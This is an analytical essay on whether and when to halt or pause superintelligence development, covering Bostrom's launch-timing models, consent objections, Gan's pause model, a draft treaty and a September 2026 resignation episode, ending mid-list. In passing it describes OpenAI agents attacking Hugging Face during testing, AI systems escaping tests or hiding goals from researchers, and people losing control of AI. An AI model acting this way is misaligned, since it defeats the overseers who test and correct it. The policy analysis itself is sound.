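The philosopher Émile Torres asks why it would be bad for a superintelligence to kill everyone. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering and early deaths. One view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, is that nothing else makes extinction bad. Another is that extinction would also be bad because of what would be lost, including future happiness, art and science. A third is that it would be better if there were no people, though most who hold this view oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

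Torres imagines a superintelligence persuading everyone, with good arguments, not to have children. The last people die about 120 years later, and nobody has died early or been forced to do anything. On the first view this outcome need not be bad at all, but on the second it is an enormous tragedy. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

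The second view fits with an impersonal view of ethics, which also counts the loss of future people who would never exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years. If so, a one in 62,500 chance of extinction would mean losing 8 billion future lives on average, about as many as there are people alive today. Suppose each future person lives for 100 years whether or not we launch superintelligence. Adding those years to both sides of Bostrom's simplest calculation lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 0.02 percent, because the 1,360 extra years for each person alive today are tiny compared with the years of life that extinction would take from future people.

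This makes even a small risk look unacceptable, but it assumes that humanity will last just as long without superintelligence. If superintelligence would prevent other disasters, giving it up could also result in the loss of trillions of lives. The launch-or-never formula also applies here, with humanity's expected lifespan in place of a person's. If humanity would last 10,000 years without superintelligence and 100,000 years after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk is 90 percent. If success would only extend humanity's future from a million years to 1.1 million, the highest acceptable risk is about 9 percent.

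The case against launching is therefore strongest if humanity is fairly safe without superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner think it is, at least by comparison. They estimate humanity's expected lifespan at hundreds of thousands of years or more counting only natural dangers, and perhaps ten to a hundred times shorter counting nuclear and biological weapons too. They think AI that nobody has shown to be safe would probably reduce it to decades. People could also reduce the danger from weapons without building superintelligence. But on an impersonal view, there is little reason never to build something that could make humanity's future much longer or better. There is more reason to wait until the risk is very low, because even a delay of centuries would be short compared with millions of years.

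People also disagree about who counts as humanity. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligence that had killed every human being. Someone who uses that definition might think little had been lost if the superintelligence went on to have a worthwhile existence. Most people who say they want to prevent human extinction presumably mean the extinction of people like themselves.

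Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of vast future populations, because this would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument supports the kind of spending Jones recommends, but it gives less support to never building superintelligence, because cost-benefit analysis must also count the lives that superintelligence might save.

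### Who gets to decide

A patient normally decides whether to have surgery, but in Bostrom's comparison the patient is all of humanity, and a few executives or politicians would decide for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

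This objection has force even if Bostrom's calculation is right. A doctor certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life would still need the patient's permission to perform it. Majority consent would not fully solve the problem, since people who voted against the launch would face the same risk of death as those who voted for it. But consent can't settle the matter by itself, because a decision never to launch would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it. Someone dying of cancer might want to take the risk, and a ban would deny them the chance.

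Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He expects most people would think it crazy to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Forum critics similarly argued that people want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end. One critic said Bostrom's starting assumptions practically guarantee his conclusion. The same critic argued that if people in 1800 had reasoned this way and could have gambled on living for 1,400 years, they would have accepted a 90 percent risk of extinction, and most likely nobody now alive would have been born.

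Bostrom replied on the forum that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, so it is worth working out separately what follows from it. He said he wasn't endorsing it as the whole truth. He agreed that concern for children is a reason to launch later, but pointed out that people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they serve everyone who might ever live, and noted that he had examined the impersonal view in earlier papers.

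These replies justify doing the calculation but not basing policy on it, and Bostrom's paper warns that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown the conclusion too easily, and fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. If they do, they will be relying on an argument that leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which many people consider one of the strongest reasons to avoid extinction.

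Bostrom considers how the best choice differs with age, health and wealth. People who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain, so they should prefer an earlier launch. For example, suppose success would give everyone 20 extra years. Someone with 10 years left could accept up to a 67 percent risk of extinction, but a child with 70 years left could accept only 22 percent. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off is a reason to launch sooner. In Jones's model, poor people also have more reason to gamble, because extra income would help them more.

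Bostrom's model gives everyone the new medicine and sets aside which countries and companies would gain the most. If only 1 percent of people received the medicine, average life expectancy after success would be 53.6 years, and the limit on acceptable risk for humanity as a whole would be about 25 percent. The other 99 percent would be risking their lives without any benefit. People who expect to profit from a launch are also poor judges of how much risk everyone else should accept. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or AI executives will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusual willingness to take risks.

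### Precaution and Pascal's wager

All of these calculations use expected value, which multiplies how good or bad each outcome is by its probability. One alternative is a precautionary rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule ignores how likely the outcomes are, and it may not favor either building superintelligence or never building it. The worst outcome of launching superintelligence is at least as bad as extinction, but people could also go extinct without it, for example in a pandemic that it would have prevented.

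The philosopher John Rawls thought a rule of this kind makes sense only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the other options could lead to something intolerable, and people care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees. The first two conditions fit superintelligence fairly well. The third depends on what superintelligence would bring. If it would mostly make comfortable people richer, they might reasonably do without it, but it is much harder to say that someone dying of Alzheimer's disease should care little about a cure.

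A more practical rule would set a maximum acceptable risk and require developers to show that the risk is below it. A government could adopt this rule without deciding how much a thousand years of life is worth or when a superintelligence might arrive. But it would still have to choose the maximum, and a limit that ignored the benefits could be too strict. For example, a hospital that refused every operation with more than a 1 percent risk of death would leave some patients to die of diseases it could have treated. The rule is easier to defend for a launch that would put everyone at risk without their consent.

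The opposite complaint is that worrying about extinction is a form of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than anything they would give up. Many people distrust this reasoning because it lets anyone justify almost any demand by promising a large enough reward or threatening a large enough loss. If the case for a halt relied on a tiny chance of losing trillions of future lives, they would have reason to distrust it too.

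At the probabilities that most AI researchers give, the case for never building superintelligence doesn't depend on reasoning like Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of a vast gain or loss outweighs everything else. A 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, counting only people alive now. That is about as many as die from all causes in 15 months, and governments take precautions against much smaller dangers. Someone might still decide that the benefits of superintelligence were worth a 1 percent risk, but that would be an ordinary judgment about risks and benefits, and the comparison with Pascal's wager would add nothing to it.

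The comparison is much more convincing when the risk is below about one in a million. At that level the expected loss is 8,000 living people, about as many as die every 70 minutes, and nobody can reliably distinguish a one in a million chance of an unprecedented event from no chance at all. Only the value of future people could then justify giving up a technology that might save millions of lives. Häggström cites Bostrom's earlier claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction would save an average of 80 people alive today, so nearly all of the value comes from people who don't yet exist. Häggström, who worries about extinction himself, has long been uneasy about policymakers taking such claims literally.

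There is no sharp line between 1 percent and one in a million at which the risk becomes high enough to justify never building superintelligence. A one in 10,000 risk of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today, which is enough to justify a great deal of safety work but probably not enough to justify giving up a cure for aging. Someone who wanted a ban at that level of risk would have to give a lot of weight to future generations or expect much smaller benefits from superintelligence.

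Arguments for launching superintelligence can have the same weakness. In Growiec and Prettner's model, when θ is 0.7, the planner would launch at any risk of extinction below 100 percent, because wealth that grows by 30 percent a year forever has infinite value. Like Pascal's wager, this argument uses an infinite payoff to justify almost any risk, and it deserves the same suspicion.

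## Whether a halt would lower the risk

A high risk of extinction justifies halting AI development only if the halt would lower that risk. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and a 20-year pause would leave that chance unchanged because researchers would learn nothing useful. The pause would only postpone the danger. Now suppose the risk is 5 percent, but a pause would halve it. The case for pausing is stronger here, even though the risk is smaller, because the pause would save 200 million lives on average, counting only people alive today.

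Judging a halt means comparing the risk with it to the risk without it. A ban on building superintelligence removes nearly all of the danger for as long as everyone obeys it. A pause ends with a launch, so it helps only if people use the time to make the launch safer. Either could also raise the risk, for example by leaving development to less careful people.

### How long it is worth waiting

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation. A patient might postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it, but the disease could kill the patient first. Bostrom uses this tradeoff to work out how long people should wait. Let *p* be the chance that a launch would kill everyone. Safety research lowers *p* at a relative rate *s* a year, so a starting risk *p*₀ falls to *p*₀ × e^(−*st*) after *t* years. As in the choice between launching now and never, *m*₀ is a person's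 yearly risk of death before the launch, and *m*₁ is that risk after a successful one.

Waiting another year lowers the risk at launch by about *s* × *p*. But a person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during that year, and would then miss out on a very long life if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − *p*. The extra year before the launch is also worth a little, about a fraction *m*₁ of the life that success would bring. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

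*sp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)

which holds until the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*s* + *m*₀)

If the risk is already below that level, people should launch at once. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50 percent. It assumes people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch.

| *s* | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait |
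|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% (already below it) | none |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3 years |

Waiting does people more harm than good when research is slow, because too many die before the launch gets much safer. Very fast research soon achieves most of what it can, so a long wait isn't needed. The longest waits make sense when the pace of research is between these extremes. If research achieves nothing, so that *s* is zero, the formula gives the same 97 percent limit as the launch-or-never choice, and a pause makes sense only for someone nearly certain of doom.

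The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the same rule, and the published waits agree with it. Bostrom states progress as a percentage fall in the risk each year, which is slightly different from *s*. An *s* of 1 is a fall of 63 percent a year. The next table gives the waits for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each column after the second adds one assumption to the column before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Simplest model | 3% discount on future years | Life after success twice as good | Extra years worth less and less |
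|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year or more, the best length of delay doesn't depend much on how people value their future years. If it lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best choice can range from launching today to waiting a generation, depending on how people value those years. The speed of safety research is therefore crucial to the decision, but nobody has measured it.

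Even a launch at the best time can be very dangerous. A critic in the forum thread *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"* points out that if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's simplest model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of the people waiting would die.

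### If only humanity's survival counts

The best wait is much longer for someone who cares only whether humanity survives. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of going extinct each year from causes other than AI, and a successful launch would remove that danger. Then *m*₀ in the formula becomes 0.001 and *m*₁ becomes zero. If *s* is 0.1, the best wait lasts until the risk from launching falls to about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years.

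The wait is longer because the yearly loss from waiting is 0.1 percent instead of 2.5 percent. Someone who dies of cancer during the pause loses the chance of a 1,400-year life, but humanity survives. The table compares three launch dates, with a starting risk of 50 percent and *s* at 0.1.

| Launch | Chance that humanity survives | Average years left for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 |
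| After 9.5 years | 80% | 899 |
| After 39 years | 95% | 545 |

The wait that is best for humanity is worse for people alive today than launching now, because more than 60 percent of them would die before the launch. But waiting 9.5 years is better than launching now for both, so people who disagree about the value of future generations could still agree on a pause of about a decade, if research makes progress at the assumed rate.

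The background hazard of 0.1 percent is only an example. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* to put the existential risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats at about 0.003 percentage points a year. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, which is roughly 300 times as much. If those threats were the only other dangers during a delay, people could wait centuries to build superintelligence.

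New technologies are a bigger problem. Engineered pandemics and other dangers from future inventions add up to about an 8 percent risk this century. That averages close to the 0.1 percent a year in the example, but much of the danger could arrive with one invention. A safe superintelligence might protect people from these technologies, which is a reason to build it first. But as McAleese notes, hurrying to build it would leave less time to make it safe. He would prefer to slow down the other dangerous technologies as well.

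Under McAleese's guesses, the best time to launch superintelligence also depends on whose survival counts. He puts the risk from launching in 2022 at 50 percent. If that risk falls by one percentage point a year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 50 years, until it is gone. Someone who wants the longest life for people alive today would launch at once, because each year of waiting gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying before a launch that has an even chance of success. That lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by slightly more than the extra percentage point of safety raises it.

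AI could make a delay more dangerous. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. If the background hazard were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the best delay for humanity would fall from 39 years to 17.

### Whether to pause early or late

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will apply to it. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months after AGI becomes available, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the earlier speed, and finally very slow progress.

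If so, a late pause lowers the risk more than an early one of the same length. For example, if a year of research removes a tenth of the risk when done before AGI exists but half when done afterward, a one-year pause would lower a 20 percent risk to 18 percent before AGI or to 10 percent after it. Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts a few months or years and comes after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. In many of his scenarios, it is best to speed up before that point.

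In another version of the model, developers keep testing the system and launch it once the results are good enough. These tests can expose a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom warns that testing has little value unless the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so developers who plan to stop just in time may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive monitoring than limiting training. More AI chips will have spread around the world by then, and some may be in secret facilities.

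Bostrom's plan also depends on a clear line between having a system and launching it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. If a system could escape during tests or hide its goals from researchers, the period after AGI would be the most dangerous time to study it, as well as the most productive.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this tradeoff for a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that set out ways to regulate the pace of American AI in *How to pace the US frontier*. In the model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at nearly all cognitive work, and there is a 75 percent chance that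 people permanently lose control of it during that time.

In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the start. The company moves its computing power from capability research to safety research, and the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing early helps because what researchers learn protects every later model, and because the AI isn't yet very dangerous during the pause. But if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is after about nine months. Even then, the timing makes little difference, since the later pause leaves a 27 percent risk and an immediate one leaves 30 percent.

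Gan assumes that safety research is useful, so the fall from 75 to 15 percent is not evidence that a pause would work. Gan set the productivity of this research to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would lower the risk to about 40 percent. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk, because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous model. In Gan's example, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research stretches the 18 months to 30, and with useless research it raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

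### How a halt could raise the risk

A halt that fails could be worse than none. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 20 percent without a halt, 5 percent if a halt holds, and 40 percent if it collapses and leaves the least careful developers in front. The halt then lowers the overall risk only if its chance of holding is above about 57 percent. Anyone who supports or opposes a halt needs an opinion about all three risks.

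A halt would most obviously leave AI development to less careful developers if only the careful ones stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei worries about this. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

A leading company could still use its lead to pause briefly. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. If the evidence of danger were clear, the rival might stop too. But the leading companies are now at most a few months apart, which leaves little time for research.

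Gan considers whether a government could limit both the danger and the delay. In the scenario, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the government promises to delay AI by no more than 12 months. It also promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below roughly 5 percent. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Reducing the danger that much would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the government can't keep both promises under any rule. A government worried about rivals therefore needs good evidence that safety research works before it can promise a safe pause of limited length.

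An international halt avoids this race, but a country might sign the agreement and continue development in secret, or start its own secret project because it suspects others of doing so. Scher and colleagues reply that the most advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. They also estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers between them, so intelligence agencies could track many of the people a secret project would need. They acknowledge that a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

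Chips could also accumulate during a pause. If chipmakers keep producing them and training then resumes all at once, AI might improve much faster than it would have without the pause, leaving people less time to adapt. Bostrom fears that in the extreme case, superintelligence could eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware. McAleese adds that cheap computing power would let more organizations build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team.

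One reply is that a company doesn't have to put all its new chips into capability research after a pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year. A company that used half its computing power for capability research before a year-long pause could return to its original pace with an eighth afterward, and use the rest for safety. This works only if rules still limit capability research after the pause, since competitors would want to use all the computing power they had. Governments could also restrict chip production during the pause.

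Gan finds that a sudden catch-up is not necessarily more dangerous, because it shortens the time people spend with each risky model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start followed by faster progress lowers the risk by almost five percentage points. But this assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how much more capable it is, not how quickly developers reach it. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the catch-up could add to the risk.

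Enforcing a halt could also give governments too much power. Bostrom worries that strong global controls could lead toward totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. If governments exempted their own armed forces, development might move into secret military projects with less public oversight. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing development is the greater danger to freedom, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, could gain unrivaled power.

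Their reply is convincing about a superintelligence that obeys its owners, but the enforcement system would still pose a danger. Under the treaty they propose, the United States and China would run that system, and each could veto changes to the limits on training. Either could therefore keep the limits in place after most of the world thought it was safe to lift them.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

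The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is meant to address several of these problems. It would apply to armies as well as companies, and it would restrict research and chips as well as training. It would limit the training of new models to 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing ones to 10²³. A technical body set up under the treaty could approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, though the United States or China could veto them.

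Limits on training are hard to check unless inspectors know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, into a facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to give up any equipment. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the point at which a training run would need approval, and about two years to reach the cap.

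The developer would submit its code and data for each run that needed approval, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. They would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method could be a sign of banned research. Inspectors could interview researchers, and countries would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

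Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The treaty's research ban would help prevent this and would also cover work on more efficient AI chips.

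A country that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection. If the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously, the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The treaty partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own spies and satellites, but those may not be able to show what a computer inside a military base is doing.

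If a country kept breaking the treaty's rules, other members would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Members would promise not to retaliate against such actions. Scher and colleagues point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. The last resort is least credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence, because they have nuclear weapons and bombing their data centers could start a war far more deadly than those strikes.

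The record of nuclear treaties is also mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. Scher and colleagues say a treaty on superintelligence has to be stricter because a single failure could be fatal. But a treaty that only delayed the first failure could still lower the risk if researchers used the time well.

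They admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. People would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and doubt that a shorter or weaker halt would be enough. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but could end before researchers had solved the problem.

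The treaty would take effect before AGI exists, when Bostrom expects safety research to progress more slowly than it will later. Researchers could continue to study and use existing models, but they couldn't train much stronger ones to test their ideas. The treaty proposal doesn't estimate how quickly the risk would fall under these conditions, although the value of such a long pause depends on it.

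Scher and colleagues thought their limits would be enough if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that progress could make them less effective. At the rate of improvement they cite, training a model with 10²⁴ operations, their cap, now achieves about as much as training one with 3 × 10²⁴ did when they published the draft. DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, one of the nearly state-of-the-art models the cap was meant to rule out. Governments that start later would therefore need a lower cap to get the same protection.

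Some preparation could start before anyone agrees to a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with measures that build trust and make each country's AI work more transparent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Preparing early would make a later halt more likely to hold, and would require giving up much less than stopping now.

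## Who wants a halt, and which of them need the extinction premise

You can't tell what someone thinks about a halt from what they think about extinction, because all four combinations of views have well-known supporters. Some people who think AI could kill everyone want to keep building it, and some who find extinction far-fetched want developers to stop.

### People who fear extinction and want a halt

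Yudkowsky and Soares have the simplest argument. They expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it, so they want governments everywhere to forbid it. In March 2023, other researchers proposed a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he hadn't signed the proposal because it understated the danger and asked for too little, and that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an air strike.

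Irving, who thinks it about as likely as not that everyone will die, belongs in this group too. So does PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The machine learning professor David Krueger also wants development to stop, but his reasons are broader. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote, describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI turned against them.

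### People who fear extinction and would keep building

Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, has warned about catastrophe for years but opposes a halt. In January 2026 he wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, because AI is so valuable to their economies and armies and nobody could enforce an agreement.

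By November Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down but not about stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can make it safe. He also objects to treating AI as if it had a fixed chance of causing disaster, since the danger depends on how carefully people build it. He is right about that, but people could also choose a halt to lower the danger.

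Bostrom takes a similar position for a different reason, the number of lives superintelligence might save, though he sees a use for a short pause late in development.

### People who want restraint for other reasons

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause, although he said the same year that extinction didn't particularly worry him. He was more concerned about the wide use of unreliable AI, for example to produce propaganda.

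Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, refused to support that proposal because they thought it dwelt on imaginary dangers. They said companies were already doing harm by exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text and images. They wanted to restrain companies without halting development, through laws that would make them disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results.

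Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further, pushing for a pause and a law against the most advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He has often argued that AI will let a few billionaires replace millions of workers, and he also warns that people could lose control of it, so he would still have a reason to support a pause if either argument failed.

These grounds don't all support the same policy. Unemployment is a reason to tax AI or limit its use, but a cap on training would do little for workers whom existing models can replace. A halt is an awkward remedy for concentrated power, because the companies with the best models when it began would keep their lead until it ended. Someone worried about their power would also want to break them up or make them share the technology.

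Lack of consent is a better reason to stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and thinks an unrestrained race between a few companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. His question matters whatever the chance of extinction. But people don't vote on most inventions, so the demand for consent is only as strong as the case that AI will change everyone's life in ways they can't opt out of.

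### People who reject both

The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In April 2023 he and LeCun explained in an online discussion why they opposed the six-month pause. Ng thought a pause would delay useful work in fields such as medicine and education, and that only governments could enforce it. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone.

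President Trump takes a similar position for more nationalistic reasons. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him saying that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that won't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't fit neatly into any of the four groups. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive more slowly, at the pace at which people and organizations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense, instead of halting development. Resilience helps against hacking and epidemics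 whether or not AI could cause extinction, but it would help much less against a superintelligence that had already taken control.

### What evidence about extinction would change

The table shows how convincing evidence that extinction is very unlikely, or that it is likely, should affect each position.

| Position | Extinction very unlikely | Extinction likely |
|---|---|---|
| Stop because everyone would die (Yudkowsky, Soares, Irving) | The main argument is gone | The case is much stronger, provided a halt would hold |
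| Stop because of extinction and loss of control (Krueger, PauseAI) | Loss of control is still a reason to pause | The same |
| Keep building despite the danger (Amodei) | Slow down only for other dangers, such as cyberattacks | Stop, if nobody can make AI safe |
| Restrain AI for other reasons (Marcus, Bender, Gebru) | No change | A new reason, and one to limit training as well as use |
| Make society resilient (Kapoor and colleagues) | Little change | Resilience is no longer enough |
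| Neither worry nor stop (Ng, LeCun, Trump) | No change | They would need another objection, such as that a halt would fail |

Evidence that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt more than anyone else's, because they are willing to enforce one with air strikes on data centers. Such a strike might be defensible as a way to save everyone's life, but hardly anyone would risk a war to protect jobs.

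Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His worry about authoritarian states wouldn't disappear in that case, but it would become a reason for a treaty. Suppose a government counts extinction as a loss of 100, coming second in the race as a loss of 10 and coming first as a gain of 10, and that it has an even chance of winning. Its rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If the government drops out, it loses 28 on average:

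0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28

If it races, it loses only 20, unless racing makes the launch more dangerous. It should therefore keep racing unless that would push the risk above 28 percent. If both sides could stop and trust each other, neither would lose anything, so even a small risk of extinction would be a reason to agree. Someone can consistently think the danger is high, refuse to stop alone and want a treaty.

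### Three open letters

Three public statements about AI call for different things and give different reasons, though newspapers often treat them as the same warning.

| Statement | What it asks for | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | At least six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, minds that might replace us, loss of control of civilization |
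| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | That reducing the risk should be a global priority | Extinction |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms, threats to national security, extinction |

GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model in March 2023, so the first letter asked companies to stop roughly where they were. It said unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. It didn't use the word "extinction", though "replace us" comes close.

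The only statement that relies entirely on extinction doesn't call for a halt, which helps explain why the heads of AI companies could sign it. Both statements that call for a halt give several other reasons, so you can't tell from a signature on either whether the signer expects everyone to die. People who agree on very little else signed the 2025 statement, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

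Under the 2025 statement, the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it was harmless. A signer who cares about public approval doesn't need the extinction premise.

### Five days in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that senior people expressed fear in private and chose milder words for the press. The post had more than 150 million views within two days,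 according to Fortune (2026).

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under. He didn't accuse them of faking it.

The post might have drawn little attention without a reply from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this more shocking than the resignation. Former employees had made frightening claims before, but Hubinger still worked there. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing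 control in the very near term.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposes that companies slow down. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI improves.

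Neither reason involves extinction. The week began with a warning that everyone might die, but the resulting plan would make sense even to someone who feared only a very expensive cyberattack.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in a similar way.
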